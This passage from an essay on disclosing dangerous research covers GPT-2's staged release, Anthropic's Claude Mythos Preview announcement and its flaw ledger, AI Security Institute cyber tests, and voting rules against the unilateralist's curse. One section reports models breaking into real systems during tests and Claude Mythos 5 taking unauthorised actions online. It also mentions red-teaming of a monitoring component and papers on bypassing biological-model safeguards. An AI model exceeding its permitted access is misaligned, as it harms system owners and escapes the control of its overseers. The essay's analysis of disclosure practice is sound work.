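All of this depends on the conference seeing the paper before the public does, which often doesn't happen. NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint before or during review, so the locker paper could be online for months before an ethics reviewer asks the authors to remove the messages. By then people will have copied it. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status if it finds a serious breach of its code, which would embarrass the authors but wouldn't retrieve the copies.

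Lent and colleagues point out that many papers about attacks on language software never go through peer review, and they fear that these papers are considerably worse than the ones they studied. Cranor and colleagues warn that preprint archives don't provide the same oversight as conferences and traditional publishers, and call the use of archives a "work in progress" in terms of responsible research.

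Happe and Cito's results don't support the fear about quality. Discussion of ethics, dual use and possible harm was about one and a half times as common in the preprints they studied as in the peer-reviewed papers. More of the preprints also came with code or prompts (68% against 40%). With only 19 papers in one group and 35 in the other, chance could explain these differences, so they don't show that preprints are better. But they also give no evidence that peer review was making authors more careful.

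Even a meeting about preventing misuse may make all its accepted papers public. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists the 38 papers accepted for a one-day event, all free to read online. Most are about measuring or preventing dangers, and one is the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues to restrict access to data on dangerous viruses. Others describe ways around the safeguards of biological models. Some abstracts carry a warning in bold red type that the paper contains harmful content. This may spare a sensitive reader, but an attacker could also use it to choose which papers to read first.

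Only the authors are therefore sure to see a hazardous paper in time, so they need to decide what to leave out before they upload anything. Conferences can still influence them with rules that apply before submission. Under the USENIX rule, for example, the duty to report a flaw starts when the authors discover it. A deadline set 45 days before publication protects the public only if posting a preprint counts as publication.

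## What have AI developers revealed when they warned about their own models?

An AI company that finds a danger in its own model can announce it without first persuading a reviewer. The company alone decides which details to leave out, and it usually hopes to sell the model. A frightening announcement can make the model sound impressive, and leaving out details can hide that it is less impressive than it sounds.

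### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company said it would not release the full model because it was worried about malicious uses, and published a much smaller version instead. People could read about the danger and try the smaller model, but they couldn't yet misuse the full one.

In May, OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. The February version was 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. Selected research institutions could study the full model in the meantime.

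OpenAI reported the results that August. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of its report, says the company had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. Its partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. The lack of known misuse is therefore only mildly reassuring, because misuse is hard to catch when the text is hard to recognise. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, so withholding it had delayed others by only months. The company published the full version in November.

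The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. Others saw a publicity stunt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that they had been repeating the same strategy of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

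### Who heard about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made the announcement that annoyed Marcus. The company said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that similar models would soon spread, possibly to less careful developers, and that defenders needed to repair the most important software before then.

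Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on Mythos's full capabilities before anyone outside the company received the model. A company official told Axios that the briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026).

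A defensive agency that has been briefed on a danger but can't test it has to rely on the company's account of how bad it is. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still couldn't use the model, according to Axios (2026), although the National Security Agency was already using it even as Pentagon officials called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA got full access only around June, and Defense One (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't given it clear guidance on what to do with the model. In the meantime, Anthropic had briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies and a House committee, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

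### Which flaws the public heard about

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's researchers published a long technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so they wrote very little about those.

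They were much more open about patched flaws, naming the software and explaining what was wrong. One example was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. In some cases they described the whole attack. For a few unpatched flaws they gave only the kind of software, such as a smartphone's lock screen, and for thousands more they gave only a rough total.

The complete attacks were the riskiest part, because a patch protects only the people who have installed it. They were also the best evidence, since other experts could check them line by line. One or two attacks would probably have been nearly as convincing as several.

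The choice of examples may also mislead. The flaws that programmers repair within a few weeks are likely to be simpler, so the public examples may be less impressive than the secret ones. On the other hand, Anthropic chose which of the patched flaws to write about, and it probably picked the more impressive ones.

### How to prove that a secret report exists

For the unpatched flaws, Carlini and colleagues used cryptographic commitments. A tester who has found a fault in Pellbox lockers could use one in the same way:

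1. She writes her report, adds a long random number at the end and saves the file.
2. She runs the file through a *hash function*, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
3. She publishes the string. Nobody can practically work backwards from it to the report.
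4. She tells Pellbox about the fault and waits for the repair.
5. She publishes the file, including the random number.
6. Anyone can now run the same calculation. If the result matches the string, she had exactly this report when she published the string.

It works because nobody knows how to make two different files that give the same string, so the tester can't write a better report later and pretend it was the original. The random number stops thieves from guessing the report. Without it, if the report were just "Pellbox lockers accept expired courier codes", a thief could try the same sentence with every brand of locker and see which one gave the right string.

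Carlini and colleagues listed fifteen such strings in April. They promised to replace each one with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people who could fix it. The strings were still there in mid-July, but few, if any, of the deadlines could have passed by then. Readers can't easily tell when a document is overdue, because each deadline is counted from a private report and the list doesn't give the report's date.

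Anthropic has since turned the idea into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry at first shows only the string and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, the entry also shows the flaw's estimated severity. When the agreed period of secrecy ends, Anthropic adds the software's name and usually the full document, so that anyone can check the document against the string.

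The ledger also makes it harder for a company to cheat by committing to a hundred guesses and later revealing only the ones that came true. Anthropic says it never removes a string, and it marks withdrawn findings, so readers can count the failures. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers won't learn what it claimed.

A commitment doesn't prove that a model found a serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even a matching file shows only that the company had written those words. The flaw might not be real or serious, and the model might have had help finding it. The ledger's documents include severity ratings from the model and any outside reviewers, which stops the company from quietly raising a rating later, but the original rating could have been too high.

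The date is also less certain than the string. Anthropic says the date in the ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first published the string. Only a copy of the page that an outsider saved at the time can prove when the string was public. This matters if the company claims to have found a flaw first.

### Testing the model without the company

Someone outside the company has to test a model to determine whether it is dangerous today, because a commitment doesn't show that. The UK's AI Security Institute did so within weeks and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

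The institute's hardest published result came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

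The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since a model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

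In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The improvement on the 32 steps could easily be luck, but no model had finished the industrial simulation before.

These tests gave the public a result from people with no product to sell. They probably revealed little that would help an attacker, because the network was invented, though the institute describes it more fully in a separate paper. The tests didn't check Anthropic's most quoted claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software.

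### The sceptics and the missing numbers

That claim attracted most of the criticism. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay with the computer scientist David Lie, compared the announcement to a "highlight reel" and asked for the full results, especially how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. If it produced thousands of false alarms, an attacker would still need experts to sort through them. Schneier thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objected to one company deciding alone whose software would be defended first. People who maintain medical devices or regional banks' systems might have found dangers that fifty large organisations missed.

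flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* reports that the model's 244-page system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, doesn't count or list the flaws the model had found, or give a rate of false alarms. The figure of "thousands" appeared only in the announcements. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited the earlier Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 such flaws, in nearly the same words.

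Anthropic later published many of the missing numbers. The table shows what it reported in April, in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), and on its disclosure dashboard (2026) in November. The columns cover different groups of findings, so they aren't strictly comparable.

| | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that people had reviewed | 198 | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376, of any severity and from several Claude models |
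| Share that were real flaws | Not given | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Agreement on severity | Same rating as the model in 89% | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical | Not given as a total |
| Patched | Under 1% of everything found | 75 of 530 serious flaws reported | 629 of 5,087 flaws reported |

False alarms were fairly rare among the findings that people reviewed. But reviewers prioritized those that looked most serious, and more than 31,000 of the 37,966 candidates had no outside review by November. The unreviewed candidates may contain more mistakes. The severity ratings also look less reliable in the larger sample. The model had rated 6,202 flaws high or critical by May, but Anthropic expected only about 3,900 to deserve that rating.

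Some of the November figures were lower than October's because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them. A company that only wanted to impress people could have kept counting the duplicates.

By May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. This is the largest number and still the hardest to check, because most of the flaws were in the partners' own software, where the public can see few details. Mozilla is one exception. It said it had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

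Mythos Preview was much less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, mentions this case in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which weighs all the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in writing attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The partners discovered far more flaws after April, but they were also spending far more money on the search.

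The security company AISLE reported that small, public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented. This supports Epoch AI's doubts about discovery, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

Epoch AI's answer seems the best available. The warning was accurate about attacks and probably somewhat exaggerated about discovery. An announcement that described the two abilities separately would have been just as safe to publish.

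### A promise that may be hard to keep

By November, about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had a known patch. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without saying so, and some reports were probably wrong. But many maintainers are volunteers, and in May several had already asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

When Schneier argued for publishing details, he assumed that the company could fix its product but preferred not to. A deadline can hurry such a company, but it does little for a volunteer who has a day job and forty reports to read. Publishing an unpatched flaw would also put the software's users at risk. Yet if Anthropic keeps extending its deadlines for publishing, the evidence for its claims stays secret. The company would do better to report fewer flaws at a time, starting with the most serious, and to pay for help with the repairs. It has begun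 to pay for such help, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

### When a test goes wrong

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as the testers intended, and that they reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured.

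Five days later the AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty set-up can't explain how it got online.

Both explanations may be true, but a company has a reason to prefer an account that blames the test environment rather than the model. Because the institute had its own access, the public heard about a case that didn't fit that account from the people who had run the test. Neither organisation needed to publish the method of a break-in to make its point. The number of incidents, what the safeguards were and how the model reached the internet are enough for most readers.

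### Alarm can sell, and so can restraint

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also suggested that the hype was a way to keep powerful AI in the hands of a select few. Altman is not a reliable judge of this, though he may still be right, because he runs Anthropic's main competitor and OpenAI has made similar claims. It had called GPT-2 too risky to release, and in the same month as Altman's accusation it announced a cybersecurity model that it would not release to the general public, as Schneier noted.

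Anthropic's defenders reply that holding back a valuable product costs money. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thought that Mythos could push the company's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars and that Anthropic had decided the risk wasn't worth it. The post objects that Wiblin gave no source for the figure and that the model might not have been ready. In that case, publishing the claims without the model would have been a good way to excite investors before the company sold shares to the public.

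Anthropic's later releases are consistent with both accounts. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and by October it was offering its most capable models to security professionals through a programme with three levels of access. Marcus could say that he had predicted the third step of "scare, hype, release", while Anthropic could point out that it had announced in April that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards.

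A company can benefit from a warning that is also correct, so its motives are a poor guide to whether its claims are true. The claims mostly held up in outside testing. The independent developer Willison (2026) reached the conclusion in the title of *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the first day, and the AI Security Institute's results later gave him some support.

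Companies may also be tempted to withhold warnings, which gets less attention because warnings that are never given don't make the news. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments do, but have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models. They want a permanent forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny. This forum could catch both false alarms and missing warnings if the outside experts could see the test results and not just a presentation about them.

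### Corrections and omissions in developers' own reports

With its announcement, Anthropic published its first system card for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A separate Anthropic risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), examines whether the model itself might behave dangerously.

Both documents begin with a list of corrections. Three days after publishing the risk report, Anthropic clarified that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have trusted the monitoring too much. In the system card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, to match the latest version of Eleos's own report. Errors in a company's summary are easier to notice when outsiders write their own reports.

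Readers can learn from a list of corrections what the company changed after publication, but not what it left out before. The ledger of software flaws is better for tracking omissions because each secret finding has a visible entry, so readers can at least count them. A developer could similarly state at the start of a system card how many passages it removed and why it removed each one.

The developer could also publish a hash of the complete text on the day of release. California makes large developers keep the full text, and an official who asks for it could use the hash to check in a few seconds whether somebody has edited it since. Without the hash, the official would have no easy way to tell. The hash wouldn't show whether the omissions were justified, so someone outside the company would still have to read the whole document. The public version could name that person and list anything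 they disagreed with.

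## Who should decide how much to reveal when experts disagree?

An outside expert who reads a developer's full report may think the public version hides too much or too little, and somebody has to settle the disagreement. The American biosecurity board settled its argument about Fouchier's bird flu paper with a vote. People who find a danger in an AI system usually have no such board. Often several of them know about the same danger, and any of them can publish it.

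### The most optimistic person decides

Suppose ten locksmiths have each discovered the hard-to-fix fault in Pellbox's metal lock. All ten want to protect the public. Publishing the details would do more harm than good, and each locksmith has a 90% chance of realising this. If they all follow their own judgement, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

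When anyone can act alone, the person most optimistic about publication decides for everybody, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even when nobody is malicious or reckless. If k people each have an independent chance q of wrongly judging disclosure to be safe, the chance that at least one of them discloses is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which approaches certainty as k grows.

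Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the magazine The Progressive then pieced together the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb. The magazine's decision overrode those of the four governments, though Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that it was wrong.

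The chance is 65% if the locksmiths make their mistakes independently. But if they all trained at the same school, they will tend to be wrong about the same things. If they were always wrong together, the chance would be only 10%, and real groups are somewhere in between.

### Deliberating, discounting and voting

The simplest remedy is for the locksmiths to compare their evidence and reasoning. But they may not know one another, and trying to find out who else knows about a secret fault can easily reveal it to more people. They may still disagree after talking, as the bird flu experts did.

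A locksmith acting alone can also correct for the curse. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the prize is worth, because the winner has probably overestimated it. Similarly, a locksmith who wants to publish should suppose that the other nine have looked at the same fault and decided against publishing, then ask whether it still seems worthwhile. In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, a person should publish only if the benefits seem to exceed the harms by about half a typical error in judgement when two people could publish, and by about one typical error when four could. They admit that few people can do this sort of calculation for a real decision.

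Their last remedy is to let the group decide, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." A locksmith can still believe the others are wrong, but should do what the group decides. Almost any fixed rule removes the bias, even letting the tallest person choose. A majority vote is better because one person's bad judgement matters less. If a vote is impossible, each locksmith can guess what the result would have been and act on it.

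The table shows how much the voting rule matters, assuming each locksmith also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful warning to be harmful.

| Who has to agree before publication | Chance that a harmful publication appears | Chance that a useful warning stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% | Almost zero |
| Any two | 26% | Almost zero |
| Six | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 65% |

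Requiring one colleague to agree cuts the risk by more than half, and the 26% already accounts for a locksmith who asks all nine others until one says yes. The rules also help when not everyone follows them. If nine locksmiths respect the vote and the tenth acts on his own judgment, the chance of a harmful publication is about 10%.

### One person can also silence everyone

The last row of the table shows the same curse in reverse. If every locksmith has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and useful warnings usually stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. They give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as a modern example.

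Their model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public. A company with a veto over a warning about its own product also wants to sell that product, so it will probably make more mistakes, mostly by favouring silence. David Relman's confidentiality agreement gave an AI company this kind of veto over whether its chatbot could be publicly named.

History gives another reason to be careful about conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and say it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have made history go better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as an admission that the historical record doesn't support them, which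 is a little stronger than what they wrote.

They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than the ones who did damage, such as the landowner who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest counting the votes of outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to go ahead. Their best reply is that the unilateralist's curse is only one influence among several. If other influences already discourage people from speaking, a little unilateralism may bring the amount of disclosure closer to the right level.

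For warnings about AI, who should decide depends on how detailed the warning is. Hardly anything stops a hobbyist from posting a working jailbreak on social media, so the unilateralist's curse is strong there, and several people should have to agree before anyone publishes the method. But contracts, nervous employers and fear of lawsuits already discourage people from saying that a product has a problem, so no single person or company should be able to veto that disclosure.

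Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues also point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that someone who withholds information can still release it later, but nobody can take back a disclosure. This is a good reason to wait when in doubt about whether to publish a method. It is a weaker reason to delay a general warning, because people can be hurt in the meantime and a later warning won't undo that harm.

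### How four organisations decide

The most detailed procedure comes from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats. Under *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), the lead researcher fills in a form before the project starts, describing any hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it and what good it might do. The form takes less than half an hour. The researcher fills in a longer form within eight weeks or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes sooner, and repeats both at the end, before publication.

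The researcher scores the likelihood and the severity of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into one of four recommendations: publish normally, publish without the hazardous parts, share the results only with people who need them, or don't do the research. For example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity would appear without its methods or sensitive data.

The grid is least reliable for the worst dangers. It gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance the same likelihood score, although the first is a hundred times as likely. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend extra care with unlikely but grave events, which include most of what worries people in biosecurity.

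The center's leaders decide. They can convene a board of inside and outside experts for difficult cases, but the board only advises them. The framework doesn't describe any way for a researcher to appeal. Since the leaders choose when to ask for advice, the board may never see a difficult case that the leaders mistake for an easy one.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, chose a rule much closer to the last row of the table. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). It does not address weapons or jailbreaks. Each project is secret (known only to listed individuals), private (known to certain groups) or public, and a new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret.

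Conjecture's policy allows a private project to be made public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. If five people work on a project and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks a useful publication. Conjecture presumably accepted this risk because it considers leaks potentially catastrophic. Consulting outsiders is the best part of the policy because they have less to gain from the decision, although the company chooses them.

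The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the same danger, decided to keep most of its results private. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) says a result stays inside the institute unless someone explicitly decides to release it, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. The update doesn't say who makes that decision or whether a researcher can contest it.

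MIRI worried that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. It also found that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to first consider whether each idea was safe to share. Temporary secrecy is enough to get this benefit, because a group can talk privately and decide later what to publish.

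Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes AI companies and non-profits, takes a more open approach in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It makes six recommendations, two each for researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. These include asking researchers to report the likely consequences of their work, managers to look for dangers earlier, and conferences to set up a separate review for risk. The coalition also warns that its advice could create a false sense of security or limit scientific openness.

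| | Who decides | Test | What happens by default | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanda and colleagues (RAND) | The center's leaders | Likelihood and severity of misuse, weighed against benefits | Publication | None described |
| Conjecture | Everyone on the project and most of the trusted outsiders | Whether it could speed up powerful AI | Secrecy, if it could | None described, but anyone can propose a change |
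| MIRI | Not stated | Usually a specific benefit to safety | Secrecy | None described |
| Partnership on AI | Authors, managers, conferences and journals | Likely consequences | Publication, with the consequences discussed | Not applicable, since it only gives advice |

Many findings will be hard to judge, so the default for unclear cases matters as much as the test for what to reveal. Secrecy is easier to defend as the default for ideas that might make AI more powerful than for evidence that a product on sale is dangerous.

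None of the four lets someone who is refused appeal to different people. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI developers set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. That would bring in more expertise, but the members would still work for the company. A government board could hear appeals, and the United States has such a board, which reviewed the bird flu papers. But Snyder and others, in a 2025 analysis cited by Atanda and colleagues, say that researchers and officials have rarely consulted it and that it has stopped advising on individual experiments since that dispute.

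### The warning about mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, the hypothetical organisms in Kevin Esvelt's experiment, faced the locksmiths' problem with much more at stake. Official US policies focus on listed pathogens, and Atanda and colleagues name mirror life among the subjects that need a broader approach. The scientists therefore had to decide largely for themselves how much to reveal. They prepared their case in private and published it together in December 2024, with a long technical report.

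There was a case for staying silent because, judging by Esvelt's experiment, many capable people learned something from the report that they would not quickly have worked out. But later AI models could have revealed it anyway.

The stronger argument for publishing is that scientists with no bad intentions could create a mirror bacterium. They can't avoid a danger they don't know about, and nobody could have privately warned every laboratory that might one day try to build such an organism. The warning also came before anyone could make one, when it could still change what people chose to work on. Publishing is harder to justify when a chatbot already gives dangerous advice, because attackers can use the warning immediately.

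The length of the warning about mirror bacteria can be defended because immunologists and ecologists couldn't have checked a one-page statement that such organisms might be disastrous, and that statement would have drawn nearly as much attention to the idea. A critic can fairly object that a patient terrorist can also learn what to aim for from a thorough explanation of why mirror bacteria would be disastrous. Another reasonable objection is that these organisms are so far from being built that alarm could hold up useful work on mirror-image molecules, which are harmless by comparison. Readers can judge the second objection much better if they have the full argument.

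Publishing as a group reduced the unilateralist's curse, since no single enthusiast decided. But a list of authors shows only who agreed. Anyone who thought the report should stay secret would probably not have signed it, so the number of signatures doesn't show how everyone who knew about it would have voted. Stating how many people were consulted and how many objected would fix this without helping an attacker.

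### What secrecy costs research

MIRI was unusually frank about the drawbacks of its policy. It expected to have more trouble recruiting and raising money, to receive fewer useful critiques from outside, and to be less help to other researchers. It also noted that the longer it withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. It still expected the policy to speed up its research overall.

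Outsiders can't easily check whether MIRI's secrecy policy worked. When the policy came out, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data on its consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). But outsiders can't count results they have never seen. MIRI had made policy and communications its main focus by 2024, but that change doesn't show that secrecy had failed.

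Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, as it did in the false alarm about botulinum toxin. In a smaller example, Atanda and colleagues write that al-Zawahiri started al-Qaeda's anthrax programme in 2001, but Pita and Gunaratna date it to May 1999. Anyone can notice the discrepancy because both accounts are public. In a confidential assessment, the wrong date, or a more important error, might go uncorrected for years.

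Some precautions against leaks make errors harder to find, even inside an organisation. Conjecture tells staff to share secret information by word of mouth where possible, because documents leave traces. But a colleague would need those traces to find out, years later, why everyone had believed something false. Wasil and colleagues instead recommend storing findings in a private repository that records when each one arrived. Written records are somewhat easier to steal than conversations, but far easier to check.

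Conjecture warns that keeping secrets can also take an emotional toll, particularly on people who mostly socialise with their colleagues, and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak. It suggests not assigning anyone only to secret projects, which is good advice for a team that works full-time on testing whether a chatbot will discuss viruses.

### A sequence for deciding

A researcher who finds something dangerous can borrow the better parts of all this. People will still disagree at every step.

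1. Divide the finding into parts and decide about each one. Most people who argue about "publishing the locker fault" can agree to say that some lockers are weak, and are really arguing about the method. They may still disagree about whether the idea alone is dangerous.
2. Write down the expected benefits and harms before hearing anyone else's view, and ask colleagues to do the same. This helps to keep their mistakes independent, which makes a vote more reliable. The estimates will still be guesses, especially for rare disasters.
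3. Tell whoever can fix the problem, and ask how many other people have reported it. If ten have, silence protects less than it seems to. The company may not answer, or may have reasons to understate the number.
4. If others know and haven't published, consider what they may have seen that you haven't. Their silence is hard to interpret, since it could reflect caution, a contract or a lack of interest.
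5. Before releasing a hazardous detail, put it to three qualified people, at least one from outside the organisation and none with a stake in the answer. If each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. It is harder to agree on who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues discuss limiting the vote to people able to act, but a vote among locksmiths leaves out everyone with a parcel in a locker.
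6. If the three vote against the detail, publish the general warning anyway, unless they also think that the warning itself would do more harm than good. Say that something is missing and who reviewed it. Some experts will object that even this attracts attackers.
7. If they refuse the general warning too, ask for written reasons, a date for reconsidering, and a second opinion from people they didn't choose. Whether a researcher may ever defy a second refusal is the hardest disagreement to settle. It is easiest to justify when the people refusing benefit from silence and the public could protect itself if it knew. Even then, the researcher should reveal that the danger exists and leave out the method.
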